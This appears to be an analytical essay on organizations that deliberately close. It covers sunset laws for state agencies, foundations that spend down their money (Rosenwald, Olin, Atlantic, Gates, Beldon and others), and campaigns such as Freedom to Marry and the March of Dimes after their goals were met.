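These studies cannot show how often organizations end themselves. The staff of a government agency normally have no legal power to dissolve it, so a legislature, president or minister usually decides. Those who decide are often the agency's opponents. Lewis's strongest political finding is that agencies are most at risk when the party that created them has lost power. When opponents abolish an agency, it has not dissolved itself to serve its purpose.

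An agency's leaders can still ask for its abolition, as the chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board did in the 1970s. Outsiders who then abolish the agency are carrying out something like its own decision, but a count would record the case the same way as a hostile closure. Lewis's data also exclude the board because it dates from before 1946.

The counts are more useful for judging theories of organizational persistence. Kaufman's 15 percent fits the view that organizations nearly always find a way to continue, but the later counts do not, at least for public bodies. The agency counts can't settle the weaker claim that organizations seldom stop unless outsiders force them to, because they include so few bodies that were free to choose whether to end.

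Trade associations are a better test because their members can decide to disband them. Glor reports that 10.6 percent of the American trade associations in one study disbanded over 83 years. The figure rises to 32.7 percent when she includes those that merged, transformed themselves or vanished from the records. Disbanding therefore accounted for a minority of disappearances, even though members didn't need a legislature's permission. Some of the associations that disbanded had presumably run out of members or money, so the share that closed to serve their purpose must be smaller.

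### State sunset laws

American states once tried to make ending agencies routine. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, after a campaign by Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group. Such a law sets expiry dates for many agencies. Before each date, reviewers examine whether the public still needs the agency and recommend that legislators continue, change or end it.

An agency's opponents normally need a majority to abolish it, and it survives if their bill never reaches a vote. Sunset clauses were meant to reverse this by ending the agency unless its supporters won a majority to renew it. Sunset laws spread quickly, and by 1981 some 36 states had one.

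Most of the agencies that legislatures ended were small, and many were boards that licensed a single occupation. In Colorado's first round of reviews, legislators ended only a few very minor boards, and the reviews cost far more than the closures saved. Legislatures nearly always renewed large agencies, often with changes to their rules or membership. Some abolished agencies passed their duties to another department, so these totals, like the federal counts, include agencies whose work continued elsewhere.

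Attendance at the hearings helps explain why. A licensing board protects existing license holders by limiting who can compete with them, so they had a strong reason to attend and lobby for renewal. The customers who might have paid lower prices without the board each had little at stake, and few of them came. A sunset clause meant that the board's supporters needed a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to abolish it, but the supporters were still better organized.

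North Carolina repealed its law in 1981, and by 1990 about a dozen of the 36 states had repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of staff and legislative time, and each one gave lobbyists another chance to press their case. Since so few agencies ended, legislators could reasonably ask whether the reviews were worth the effort. Supporters replied that the reviews improved the agencies that survived, which is probably true in some cases, but it wasn't the benefit promised when the laws were passed.

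Texas kept its sunset law and gave the reviews to a permanent commission with its own staff, which covers most state agencies about every twelve years. The state has ended dozens of agencies, many by moving their functions elsewhere. A serious review seems to need people from outside the agency whose regular job is to conduct it.

Once a limited-life foundation has spent its money, no vote can renew it. A state agency with an expiry date, by contrast, still has a budget and staff, and the legislature can extend its life, so the expiry clause only guarantees that somebody will raise the question of whether to do so.

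### Foundations that plan to close

Foundation boards usually have the power to close their organizations, and they don't face a rival political party that wants to abolish them. Their choices are therefore better evidence about self-dissolution than the fate of public agencies is. But most of the available figures cover foundations' plans to close rather than actual closures.

In 2009 the Foundation Center, which collected data on American grant-makers, published a survey of 1,074 family foundations. Twelve percent, or about 130 foundations, planned a limited life, and 25 percent had not decided. Most of the rest expected to be perpetual. The 12 percent is slightly above Ostrower's estimate for American foundations in general.

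The undecided group was about twice as large as the group with a plan to close, so its choices will have the most effect on the share of foundations that eventually close on purpose. Based on the survey, that share could be about a quarter of the 1,074 if every foundation with a plan keeps to it and half the undecided ones join them. It could also be 6 percent if half of those with plans change their minds and none of the undecided ones close.

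More recent surveys can show whether limited-life plans are becoming more common only if the change is large. The National Center for Family Philanthropy has surveyed 524 family foundations. In a random sample of that size, a true share of 10 percent could easily come out between about 7 and 13 percent, so a rise or fall of two points since 2009 could be chance. Foundations also choose whether to answer such surveys, and those that have thought about their future may be more willing to answer.

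Percentages of foundations count each foundation equally, regardless of how much money it has. The Gates Foundation, which plans to close in 2045, counts the same as a family fund that makes a handful of grants a year. If a few very large foundations decide to close by a set date, the share of charitable money with an end date can rise sharply while the share of foundations with one barely changes.

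The consulting group Bridgespan identified 52 foundations that had spent all their money or committed to doing so. Thirty-eight had announced their plans between 2000 and 2012, and about six in ten of those had already spent everything. This is much better evidence than a survey answer, because it shows that many of these foundations did what they announced.

The other four in ten did not necessarily break their promises, since some may not have reached their closing dates. A foundation that announced a fifteen-year spend-down in 2010, for example, could not have finished a few years later. Lewis had the same problem with agencies that still existed in 1997, some of which would end soon afterward. Both counts therefore give a minimum for the share that eventually ends.

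A bias in the opposite direction comes from foundations that keep their plans private for years, as the Pear Foundation did. If a foundation drops its plan during that time, the plan is never counted. If it instead announces the plan shortly before its last grant, it is almost certain to finish. Bridgespan's figure of six in ten therefore covers only plans that foundations made public, and the completion rate for all plans is probably lower.

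Following one group over time, as Lewis did with agencies, would give a better estimate. A researcher could find out which of the 130 or so foundations that planned a limited life in 2009 have closed, which have moved their closing date and which have become perpetual. American private foundations file an annual tax return with a box to mark it as their last, so closures should be traceable. The researcher would still have to ask each board why its foundation closed, because foundations tick the same box whether the family lost interest or the work was finished.

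## Foundations that spent all their money

For *A Date Certain*, a study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, Loh and Buteau (2017) interviewed leaders of 11 foundations with planned endings. The most common reason the leaders gave for closing was that they wanted the foundation's money to achieve more. Most other foundation leaders disagree. When the center asked foundation chief executives in 2016 to judge 24 practices that might increase their impact, spending down ranked 23rd.

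The case for spending down begins with arithmetic. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and earns 7 percent a year. American private foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets annually, and one that pays only that gives away $50 million in the first year. If its trustees instead spend an equal sum at the end of each year and run out after *n* years, they can spend

*A = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

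Here *A* is the yearly sum, *P* the starting fund and *r* the rate of return. Over ten years, this comes to about $142 million a year, nearly three times as much. Over 20 years it is $94 million. Over 50 years it is $72 million, barely more than the $70 million the fund earns in its first year, so a closing date that far away does little to raise annual giving.

The foundation that closes after ten years can give more in that decade because it keeps nothing for later grants. It gives away $1.42 billion in all, while the perpetual foundation gives away about $550 million over the same period. But the perpetual foundation still has $1.22 billion at the end of the decade, and its total giving overtakes that of the closed foundation in its 23rd year.

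One objection to closing a foundation is that the money will be gone when a better use for it appears. Invested at 7 percent a year, a dollar becomes about $1.97 in ten years, so spending it now is better only if a dollar does about twice as much good now as it would then. That is easy to believe for a spreading infection, because preventing one case today can prevent many later, but harder to believe for scholarships, since students ten years from now will probably need them about as much.

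The Beldon Fund, an environmental foundation and one of the four that Ostrower studied, spent close to what the formula recommends. In 1998 its founder, John Hunting, raised its assets from $10 million to more than $100 million and announced that it should spend everything within ten years. On $100 million, the formula gives $14.2 million a year. A member of Beldon's staff told Ostrower that it spent $14 million to $15 million a year, and that a perpetual Beldon could have spent only $3 million to $4 million. Its trustees believed that the higher spending allowed a modest foundation to lead its field and attract other funders. One of them conceded that the argument is weaker for a huge foundation, which can make huge gifts while spending only 5 percent of its assets a year.

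### Rosenwald's case against perpetual gifts

Julius Rosenwald, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up his fund in 1917. It is best known for helping to build more than 5,300 elementary schools for black children in 15 Southern states. Rosenwald paid between a quarter and a third of the cost, while governments and local people, mostly black families, paid the rest. In 1928 he told his trustees to spend all the fund's money within 25 years of his death, writing that "coming generations can be relied upon to provide for their own needs."

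Rosenwald explained his thinking to the public in two magazine essays in 1929, which Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade* describes. He argued first that nobody can know what people will need in 500 years. Like Turgot's leper hospitals, his examples were endowments for needs that had since disappeared. Bryan Mullanphy had left money to help travelers stranded in St. Louis while heading west by covered wagon, and the money sat unused once the railroad arrived. Benjamin Franklin had endowed funds for young tradesmen who had finished their apprenticeships, a group that later disappeared.

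Rosenwald also objected that perpetual gifts would let the fortunes of his day influence the nation's affairs centuries later. According to the news agency JTA, he likened those fortunes to the manna in the Bible, which melted at the end of each day. Finally, he had seen trustees hoard capital, and even add to it from surplus income, and he thought that organizations that go on indefinitely nearly always become bureaucratic.

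The Mullanphy and Franklin funds are weaker evidence against perpetuity than Rosenwald wanted. They failed because their terms were too narrow, and a perpetual fund with a broad purpose could have moved on to something useful, which is roughly what Mill had recommended. Rosenwald partly accepted this, since he also asked for laws that would let trustees redirect obsolete charities. Only his argument about trustees counts against perpetuity itself, because a broad purpose doesn't make timid trustees spend. But the remedy in his second essay was milder than the rule for his own fund. He wanted donors to let trustees spend perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the capital in any year, on top of the income, if they saw a good use for it.

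Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, replied that he was less certain future generations would be as generous as Rosenwald expected. If they are not, spending everything now leaves them worse off. Rosenwald was right about his own family. All five of his children started foundations, each of which closed when its founder died. But the children of one very rich man are poor evidence about future donors in general.

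The fund's hardest years began within months of the essays. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund* (2007) recounts that all the fund's assets were in Sears shares, which fell from $190 before the crash of October 1929 to $10 in June 1932. The fund had been worth $40 million at its height, and at the June 1932 price the same shares would have sold for about $2 million. Rosenwald died in January 1932, leaving pledges that the fund still had to pay. His son Lessing and the fund's head, Edwin Embree, asked other philanthropies for help. A Carnegie philanthropy gave $200,000. The Rockefeller lawyers refused a loan, then arranged for the General Education Board, a Rockefeller body, to provide more than $250,000, some of which the fund had to repay.

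These grants and a recovery in Sears shares saved the fund. It later paid for fellowships for black artists and scholars, including one that supported Ralph Ellison while he wrote *Invisible Man*. Embree closed it in 1948, nine years before the deadline. The rescue somewhat supports Lowell, because a fund whose founder disapproved of perpetual endowments survived partly on money from one that Andrew Carnegie had left. But the General Education Board later spent all its money too, according to Atlantic Philanthropies' *Time is of the Essence*.

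Peter Ascoli, Rosenwald's grandson and biographer, regretfully concluded that his grandfather's campaign against endowments had little effect. A few wealthy men loosened the terms of their gifts. In 1969 two members of Congress proposed requiring new foundations to close within 25 years of the donor's death, as Rosenwald had required of his own, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

### Closing to prevent drift

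John M. Olin, whose company made chemicals and ammunition, started his foundation in 1953. After armed students occupied a building in 1969 at Cornell, his old university, he turned the foundation toward defending free markets and conservative ideas. He feared that later trustees would use his money against his views. Rosenwald influenced him, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*. Olin limited the foundation's life because he wanted trustees who had known him to spend the money, and to concentrate it for greater effect.

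Olin required the foundation to spend its assets within about a generation of his death, which came in 1982. He set no date, so the trustees had to judge when to finish, and the plan worked only if enough of them lived and stayed until the money was gone. This weakness became clear in 2000 with the death of William Simon, a former Treasury secretary who had been the foundation's president since 1977. The remaining trustees made the last grants in 2005, bringing the total to about $370 million. Much of it went to university programs that apply economics to law, and to new groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

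The foundation avoided drift, but its design made drift unlikely, since the money ran out while people Olin had chosen were still in charge. Nobody can know what a perpetual Olin Foundation would have become. Closing also shifted the risk of drift to the grant recipients. After the last grant, a university could change an Olin program, and the foundation would not be there to object or withhold further money. The Federalist Society, another recipient, has kept to its purpose and grown with other people's money.

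### Spending quickly against an epidemic

Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, and his wife, Irene, agreed to give away most of their fortune in about ten years. He died in 1984, before most of the giving had begun, and she carried out the plan. Between 1987 and 1996 the Aaron Diamond Foundation gave roughly $220 million to medical research, education and the arts in New York.

Irene Diamond put a large share of the foundation's research money into fighting AIDS, which was killing thousands of people a year in the city. The foundation funded fellowships for young scientists and helped establish the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center, which opened in 1991 under the virologist David Ho. Ho and his colleagues helped show how fast the virus multiplies in the body and why doctors should treat it with several drugs at once. Combination treatment spread in 1996, and American deaths from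 AIDS fell by more than 40 percent the next year. The foundation closed at the end of 1996, as its founders had wished.

By the arithmetic above, a perpetual foundation of similar size would have given away a little over a third as much in that decade, perhaps $85 million. This is the strongest of these cases for spending quickly, because money that arrived ten years later could not have helped the people who had died in the meantime. It is impossible to say how much sooner the treatment came because of the foundation, because the federal government was spending more than $1 billion a year on AIDS research by the mid-1990s and drug companies developed the medicines. The research center had to find other support, which it did, and it is now part of Columbia University.

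### Closing under a living founder

Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, set up Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and secretly transferred almost everything he owned to it two years later. The foundation had no closing date at first. In 2002, with Feeney's encouragement, its board resolved to spend all its money, and it later chose 2016 as the year for its last grants.

Feeney was still alive to explain what he meant, while Olin's trustees had to remember or guess what Olin had meant. But Feeney had given the money away irrevocably, and a board controlled it. Around 2010 he fell out with the foundation's leadership over how to use what remained. He preferred large projects such as university buildings and hospitals, while the managers had put more into advocacy. The chief executive left in 2011, and a longtime associate of Feeney's took over and finished spending the money.

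Atlantic made its last grant, $7 million to Cornell, in December 2016. It stayed open to oversee its existing grants until September 2020, when Feeney, then 89, signed the papers dissolving it. It had given away about $8 billion. Feeney's presence may have made it easier to keep the promise, since anyone who wanted to extend the foundation's life would have had to argue with him. Because he was still alive, he and the board could also disagree about the last of the money.

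### The Gates Foundation's promise

The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation to announce its own closure, but its deadline has not yet arrived. When Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started it in 2000, its first charter provided for it to close several decades after their deaths, as he recalled in a foundation statement. In 2006 the foundation promised to spend all its money within 50 years of the deaths of its trustees, who then included the investor Warren Buffett. By 2025 it was due to close within 20 years of Gates's death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In May 2025 Gates replaced that rule with a fixed closing date of December 31, 2045.

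Gates expected the foundation to spend more than $200 billion before then. PBS (2025) reported that it had an endowment of $77 billion and that he promised to add 99 percent of his remaining fortune, worth about $107 billion. Those sums come to about $184 billion, so the plan needs some investment growth. Gates acknowledged in the announcement that the total would depend on markets and inflation (Africa Solutions Media Hub, *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years to accelerate progress*, 2025).

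Ordinary returns would give the Gates Foundation much more than $200 billion to spend. At a 7 percent return, $184 billion could fund spending of about $17 billion every year, almost twice the foundation's 2026 budget, for 20 years. This comparison is rough, because Gates will hand over his fortune gradually and its value could fall. But if markets do well, the foundation may find it harder to spend the money than to raise it.

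The Gates Foundation has so far raised its spending and begun to limit its size. Beasley (2026), in *One year after Bill Gates surprised with the choice to close his foundation*, reported a record budget of $9 billion, up from $8.74 billion. The board capped operating costs at $1.25 billion, about 14 percent of the budget, because they were on course to approach 18 percent by the end of the decade. To stay under the cap, the foundation will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 jobs by 2030. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reported that in September 2026 the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI could not replace the billions that governments had cut from global health.

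A perpetual foundation might have done any of this. A steady fall in the Gates Foundation's assets, after counting Gates's gifts, would be better evidence that it is spending down. Its goals may also make the 2045 closing date hard to keep. In the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026), Suzman listed three, including an end to preventable deaths of mothers and children. Some of that work will almost certainly be unfinished in 2045, when Gates would be 90, and a board that wanted more time would have a sympathetic reason to ask for it. The rule for when the foundation must close has changed before, though the last two changes both made the closing earlier.

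There is little experience to guide a closure as large as the Gates Foundation's. The 18 foundations in a group for chief executives of limited-life foundations have assets of $26 million to $1 billion, according to the Johnson Center's *Limited-Life Philanthropy*. Even Atlantic gave away less in its whole life than the Gates Foundation plans to spend in 2026.

### What a closing date does to focus

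Ostrower interviewed 60 people for her study. For two foundations, Beldon and the Cary Trust, she spoke to grantees after the final grants, when they could no longer hope for more money. Loh and Buteau's study covered more foundations, 11 in all, but they interviewed only the leaders, and almost all of the foundations had yet to close. At least three of the 11 have since closed, including the Lenfest Foundation and the Whitman Institute. One of the 11, the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, paid for the research. Neither study compared these foundations with similar perpetual ones.

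People in both studies said that a closing date made them set priorities. AVI CHAI, a Jewish foundation, limited its North American grants to two fields after it decided in 2005 to spend down, and its trustees later scored every program to decide which to end first. The Bechtel foundation merged four programs into two, then dropped local services to work on a few large reforms. Grantees noticed the focus too, and one told Ostrower that they never had to worry about the Cary Trust changing its priorities because of a seminar its staff had attended that year.

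A fixed closing date may be only part of the reason these foundations focused their grants. The Cary trustees narrowed theirs in the mid-1970s, more than 30 years before they closed, because they thought they were spreading the money too thinly. A perpetual foundation's trustees could have done the same. Beldon had only ten years, yet it funded too many things at first and didn't settle on two main programs until 2003. One trustee thought 15 years would have allowed a calmer start.

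Spending faster also takes practice. The Fund for Democratic Communities in North Carolina gave its investment managers a ten-year spending forecast in about 2010, then missed its target in each of the next four years. Its directors found that they needed closer relationships with the groups they funded before they could spend well at that rate. The formula for level spending doesn't account for the time this takes. A foundation that can't use $142 million well in its first year should spend less then and more later. Beldon originally planned to do this, with its heaviest spending in the middle years.

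Spending quickly also rules out some problems. Beldon had begun to fund work on global warming, which its staff considered the most important issue of all, but withdrew because they didn't think they could make a difference before the money ran out. Hunting had wanted to spend quickly because environmental problems were so pressing, yet his deadline led the foundation away from the largest one. A general objection to foundations closing is that they will miss a better use for their money later. Beldon already knew of one and still could not wait for it. It could have left money to a longer-lived group working on climate change, but its trustees thought endowments would contradict its mission.

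### Investing money that has to run out

A perpetual foundation can usually wait for share prices to recover after a crash, but one that is about to close must sell its investments to pay its grants. In 2005 the Cary trustees decided to hold no shares by 2008. They sold the last of them days before the market collapsed, and finished with more money than they had expected. Beldon also moved out of shares as its closing date approached, and closed with a surplus. Neither foundation had predicted the crash, but both avoided it because they timed their sales to their closing dates.

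Foundations with later closing dates fared worse. The Andrea and Charles Bronfman Philanthropies lost more than 20 percent of its assets in the recession, and Charles Bronfman, who was still alive, put in more money so that it could finish properly. AVI CHAI also lost heavily, and its trustees moved the closing date from 2026 to 2019 rather than cut their yearly grants. The 2008 losses also upset the forecasts at Jacobs, which moved its closing date later. A closing date that depends on having enough money can therefore change even when nobody wants to break the promise.

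Foundations that plan to close usually move from shares into bonds and cash as the closing date approaches. This lowers their expected return somewhat, so trustees do not want to start too early. The Bechtel foundation's finance chief said it wasn't ready to give up returns with seven to nine years left. The Rosenwald Fund shows that holding shares is much more dangerous when all the money is in one company and the founder has promised grants based on its share price.

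### Keeping staff until the last day

A foundation that plans to close can keep its staff most easily when the closing date happens to suit them. At the Cary Trust, for example, the two senior staff members were near retirement. The trustees still gave staff severance based on length of service and a bonus for staying.

Beldon had younger staff and had to plan more carefully. It set a leaving date for each person and told them at least 18 months ahead. Those it most wanted to keep could earn a bonus by staying until their date. It paid for training and help finding new jobs, and kept a senior consultant on call in case somebody left early. Some did, including the executive director, who took another post shortly before the end. The program director took over for the final year. Keeping up morale was hard because the closure coincided with a recession.

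AVI CHAI went further. Employees who stay until the foundation's last day can draw their pensions at once, while those who leave sooner must wait until 65. When Loh and Buteau did their interviews, nobody who qualified had left. Yossi Prager, who ran the North American office, worried that these "golden handcuffs" discouraged people from taking good jobs elsewhere. The scheme also bears on the theory that employees keep organizations alive, because staff who qualify gain if the foundation closes on time and lose something if the trustees postpone the closing.

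Closing can also require hiring. The Bechtel foundation grew from nine employees to a peak of 40 because it had more money to give away each year. It later had trouble finding experienced people willing to carry out grants that others had chosen. The Lenfest Foundation used consultants partly so that fewer people would eventually lose their jobs. A foundation that expands in order to close temporarily has more employees with an interest in its survival, and they depend on the trustees to keep to the closing date.

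### What happens to the grantees

The most serious objection to closing is that it leaves other organizations without support. The Cary trustees tried to avoid this by giving away income while the trust lasted and keeping the capital for final grants. One trustee argued that larger yearly grants would only have made the recipients twice as dependent before the money stopped. More than 60 percent of the assets went to an ecological research institute that the trust had helped create on Mary Flagler Cary's land. The trust offered about 35 to 40 other groups endowment money if they could match it, and most did, despite the recession. When a group fell short, the trust matched what the group had raised. One grantee expected its new endowment to yield more each year than Cary's annual grants had provided.

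Beldon's trustees rejected endowments because an endowment needs a lot of capital to produce a useful income. They gave large grants for general costs, paid for help with fundraising and introduced grantees to other foundations. One grantee easily replaced Beldon's money. Another attracted new donors with a Beldon challenge grant but lost them when the grant ended. A third was doing well but said that other groups had closed, or were about to, because they could not replace the funding.

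Figures from the MAVA Foundation, a Swiss conservation funder that planned to close in 2022, suggest that grantees underestimate the danger of losing a funder. In 2018, 85 percent of its current grantees were confident or very confident of finding other money. Among former grantees, 75 percent said their work had shrunk, or in rare cases stopped, after MAVA's support ended. Mansson (2020) reports both figures in *The Experiences of a Foundation With a Limited Life*, and as MAVA's director she had no obvious reason to make the results look bad. The gap is large, though it may partly reflect differences between the two groups, since MAVA could have dropped some former grantees because their projects were struggling.

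MAVA had contributed to the problem. Its founder, Luc Hoffmann, liked to fund good work whether or not anyone else did, and sometimes MAVA paid for an entire organization. At the end of 2018, 47 percent of its direct grantees still relied on it for at least 30 percent of their money. Hoffmann had always intended the foundation to stop in 2022, but MAVA did not begin actively telling grantees until 2015, and was so vague that many assumed nothing would change. A few still believed his family would keep paying. MAVA then set aside $50 million to help grantees survive without it and refused to be the only funder of any large program.

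Other foundations acted earlier to limit the damage. The Bronfman foundation took on no new grantees in its last four years. AVI CHAI agreed to pay no more than half the cost of new projects, so that each would have another funder from the start. It also stopped supporting some groups it thought could not survive alone and tried to merge others. Prager called these decisions the most difficult since the choice to close. They protect the foundation's legacy, but when a weak organization loses its funding, the people it serves may lose help they need.

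A perpetual foundation does not guarantee support either. One Beldon grantee complained of foundations that pay for seven years and then change their interests without telling anyone, and preferred Beldon's repeated warnings. A foundation that gives years of notice and leaves its grantees with reserves may therefore do less harm by closing than many foundations do by changing their interests. If it is the largest funder in a small field, though, all its grantees have to look for new money at once, and there may be no other funders to ask.

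### Keeping what a foundation has learned

When a foundation closes, it can leave its files to a library, but it loses the judgment of its staff. Beldon hired a writer in 2007 to record how it was spending down, gave its archives to a university and left a website. Most of the leaders Loh and Buteau interviewed also wanted to preserve what they had learned, but they differed on how to do it and when to start.

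Other foundations have used some of these records. Several of the leaders had relied on the accounts that Beldon, Atlantic, AVI CHAI and the Bronfman foundation gave of their closings. Knowledge of a field is harder to write down, and an archive can't replace a funder's advocacy or partnership. Beldon's grantees said they had lost people who argued for them with other funders, and a Cary grantee missed working with a partner who had cared about the same stretch of coast for decades.

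Some of the knowledge survives because people take it to their next job. The John Merck Fund, which planned to close in 2021, had a board member who had worked at both Beldon and Atlantic, and it put that person in charge of planning the closure. The fund's director called this one of the best things it had done. Beldon also left money with the Tides Foundation, a public charity, partly to pay for an evaluation of its work several years after it closed. The evaluation could help other foundations decide how to spend their money, though it would come too late to change Beldon's own grants.

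## Campaigns that won, and what they did next

A campaign can't choose when it will win, so it can't plan its closing around a fixed date as trustees spending down a foundation can. Freedom to Marry's staff spent the first half of 2015 waiting for the Supreme Court to rule, not knowing whether their work was about to end or would continue for years. A campaign also has to persuade people to keep giving until it wins, and it may have members who can vote on whether it closes.

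### How Freedom to Marry closed

Freedom to Marry had a single aim partly because the larger gay-rights groups had been slow to adopt it. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, recounts that in 1990 three same-sex couples in Hawaii asked two national groups to take their case against the state's marriage ban. Both declined. One was Lambda Legal, where Evan Wolfson was a lawyer. These groups prioritized problems such as discrimination at work, and some activists thought marriage was a patriarchal institution that gay people should reject. Wolfson later founded Freedom to Marry to work on marriage alone. Most accounts date it to 2003, though Soskis gives 2001. The larger groups were still operating in 2015 and could defend the victory, which made it safer for Freedom to Marry to close.

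Wolfson's best-known statements that he had promised to close came after the ruling. That summer he also said closing had been the tentative plan for months, according to the radio station WFDD. He seems to have stated an intention early and never turned it into a binding rule. The best evidence that he meant it is that in January 2015, five months before the ruling, he told employees the organization would pay them for at least three months after the court's decision, and that they could work flexible hours in that time while they looked for other jobs.

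Wolfson wanted to keep his staff from worrying about their futures while the case was pending, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. He needed them to stay and concentrate until the ruling, as Beldon and AVI CHAI needed their staff to stay until the last grants were made. He didn't need to buy their agreement to the closure, because the decision was not theirs.

The court ruled on June 26. In July the organization held a party attended by Vice President Joe Biden, and the next morning Wolfson and his team met to plan the shutdown, according to Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever*. They expected most of the 30 or so staff to leave by December and a few to stay until February. By early October they had closed the Washington office and removed the "donate" button from the website. Wolfson's team helped place employees with other nonprofits, some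 of which had started asking for them within days of the ruling.

The remaining staff prepared the organization's papers for Yale University and worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on an oral history. They also turned the website into a guide for other campaigns. Leftover money was to go to partner organizations. Dallas Voice reported that Freedom to Marry's last day of business was February 29, 2016, eight months after the ruling. Wolfson later advised marriage campaigns in other countries.

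Reason quoted the Stanford sociologist Douglas McAdam as saying that campaigns that achieve their aim more typically find a new cause than disband. Some people feared that Freedom to Marry was stopping too soon. Some Southern states had resisted for years after the Supreme Court declared school segregation illegal in 1954, and in 2015 a few county clerks were refusing to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples.

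The resistance turned out to be small, and other groups dealt with it. Lambda Legal launched a website to track where problems arose. When a Kentucky clerk, Kim Davis, refused to issue licenses, the American Civil Liberties Union represented the couples who sued her. In 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion, Congress passed a law requiring the federal government and every state to recognize existing same-sex marriages. All of this happened without Freedom to Marry. But nobody could have been sure in 2015 that it would, and closing would have been much riskier for a campaign with no larger allies.

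### Money for other gay and transgender causes

The American Foundation for Equal Rights also closed after the ruling, but with much less warning. Its announcement, which The Advocate printed in full, described its mission as arguing for marriage equality before the Supreme Court. Its lawyers had already argued there in 2013, but the court disposed of their California case on a technicality, which restored same-sex marriage in that state without settling the question for the rest of the country. The foundation had carried out its mission as worded but had not achieved what it wanted, so it continued, and it helped win marriage rights in Virginia.

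When it did close, it dedicated its remaining resources to the wider fight for equality and urged its supporters to give to the Human Rights Campaign, the largest American gay-rights group. Chad Griffin, who had founded the closing organization, was by then president of the Human Rights Campaign. Supporters could choose whether to give, but the closure also helped the group Griffin now led. Freedom to Marry planned to give its leftover money to several partners, which raised fewer questions about who would benefit.

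Leaders of other groups worried that the victory would leave their causes short of money. Mara Keisling, who ran the National Center for Transgender Equality, said foundations were giving little to transgender groups despite wide public interest. Kevin Jennings of the Arcus Foundation, a large funder of gay and transgender causes, feared the ruling was "creating a false impression that this problem is solved." Marc Solomon, Freedom to Marry's campaign director, conceded that resources might decline.

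Their complaint was mainly about donors and the ruling, but it also applies to the closure, because an organization that celebrates its success and shuts down may strengthen the impression that gay and transgender people have won everything they need. Keisling objected that nobody paying attention had thought marriage was even the movement's primary purpose.

The closure itself seems to have done limited damage, judging by the sums involved. Wolfson estimated that private donors gave $120 million to the marriage campaign. According to Soskis, the 100 largest foundation funders gave $784 million to gay and transgender causes of all kinds from 2010 to 2015 alone. Marriage and civil unions received just under 10 percent of foundation money for such causes between 1970 and 2010. Most of the foundation money therefore never depended on the marriage campaign, though some individual donors may have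 cared about little else.

If Freedom to Marry had stayed open, it would have competed with transgender groups for the same grants. By closing, it released experienced staff and some money. The small groups Keisling had in mind could still lose out, because the staff and donors were free to choose better-known organizations. A campaign that wants its closure to help neglected causes could reserve its leftover funds for groups working on those causes and introduce its donors to these groups before it wins, while it still has their attention.

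### Why the polio foundation could change

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, faced a harder decision because a vaccine could not cure people who were already paralyzed. During the 1957 fund drive, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, had to correct a newspaper interview about what it might do once polio was under control, because some readers thought he meant that polio was already beaten. He replied in *O'Connor Says Polio Victory Still in Future* that the foundation had an obligation to at least 80,000 existing patients and that the drive was desperately short of money.

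Campaigns that depend on small gifts generally face O'Connor's difficulty. Donors may stop giving before the work is finished if a campaign discusses its end openly, but keeping quiet leaves nobody able to prepare. Freedom to Marry could speak more freely because no patients depended on it for care, and because its work became more exciting to support as victory approached.

David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers just as the vaccine was arriving and published his findings in 1957. He predicted that the foundation would adapt successfully because its volunteers had already turned it into "something other than a special purpose association". Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* reports that the prediction had proved correct by 1967. He was judging his own prediction, but the foundation was by then well established in its new field.

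Part of Sills's explanation is how people came to volunteer. He found that most people join an association because somebody asks them to, not because they are looking for an outlet for a particular interest. A woman who collected dimes because her neighbor had invited her could just as well collect them to fight birth defects. She might value the company or the feeling of helping her town, neither of which depended on polio. Parents of paralyzed children had a stronger tie to the original cause, but the foundation did not rely on them alone.

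The foundation's structure also mattered. Sills distinguished national organizations that are loose federations of self-governing groups from those he called corporate, whose local chapters are branches of a central authority. The polio foundation was corporate. It had 3,100 chapters, run largely by volunteers, and O'Connor did not need their votes to change its purpose.

He explained the new aims to volunteer leaders over a closed-circuit telecast. A chapter chairman from rural Utah watched it in Salt Lake City and came home calling the plan "an exciting new concept", according to the local newspaper report *Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*. Volunteers who disliked the change had no way to block it, though they were free to leave.

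An organization that had outlived its cause could still decline even with willing volunteers. In the 1930s the Townsend movement campaigned for government pensions for the elderly, partly to lift the country out of the Depression. When the Depression ended and private pension plans spread, the movement turned to recreation for its members and supported itself by selling goods, but its membership fell sharply. Unlike the polio foundation, it no longer offered its volunteers work that outsiders considered important.

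### Whether the new purpose served the public

The strongest evidence that the change did good is the medical work the foundation supported. In the 1960s, it funded the microbiologist Robert Guthrie, who developed a blood test for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless a baby starts a special diet early. In the 1970s, it promoted regional networks for newborn intensive care, and it later funded work on a drug that helps premature babies breathe. *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a history from Arizona State University, describes all three.

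The history also credits a national campaign, begun in 1999, to persuade women to take folic acid, a vitamin that prevents some defects of the brain and spine. The share of women who knew of folic acid's benefits rose from 4 percent in 1995 to 24 percent in 2004. The March of Dimes can take only part of the credit, because it ran the campaign with several medical bodies and some of the increase may have come before 1999.

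If the foundation had closed, other funders might have paid for some of this research, since the federal medical research budget was growing quickly in the 1960s. But the foundation's most valuable asset was a network of volunteers who could raise money in almost every county. It could not simply have handed over that network the way the Cary Trust handed its capital to a research institute, and the network would probably have broken up within a year or two of a closure. Sills's evidence therefore supports the argument that continuing served the public, as well as explaining why the foundation was able to continue.

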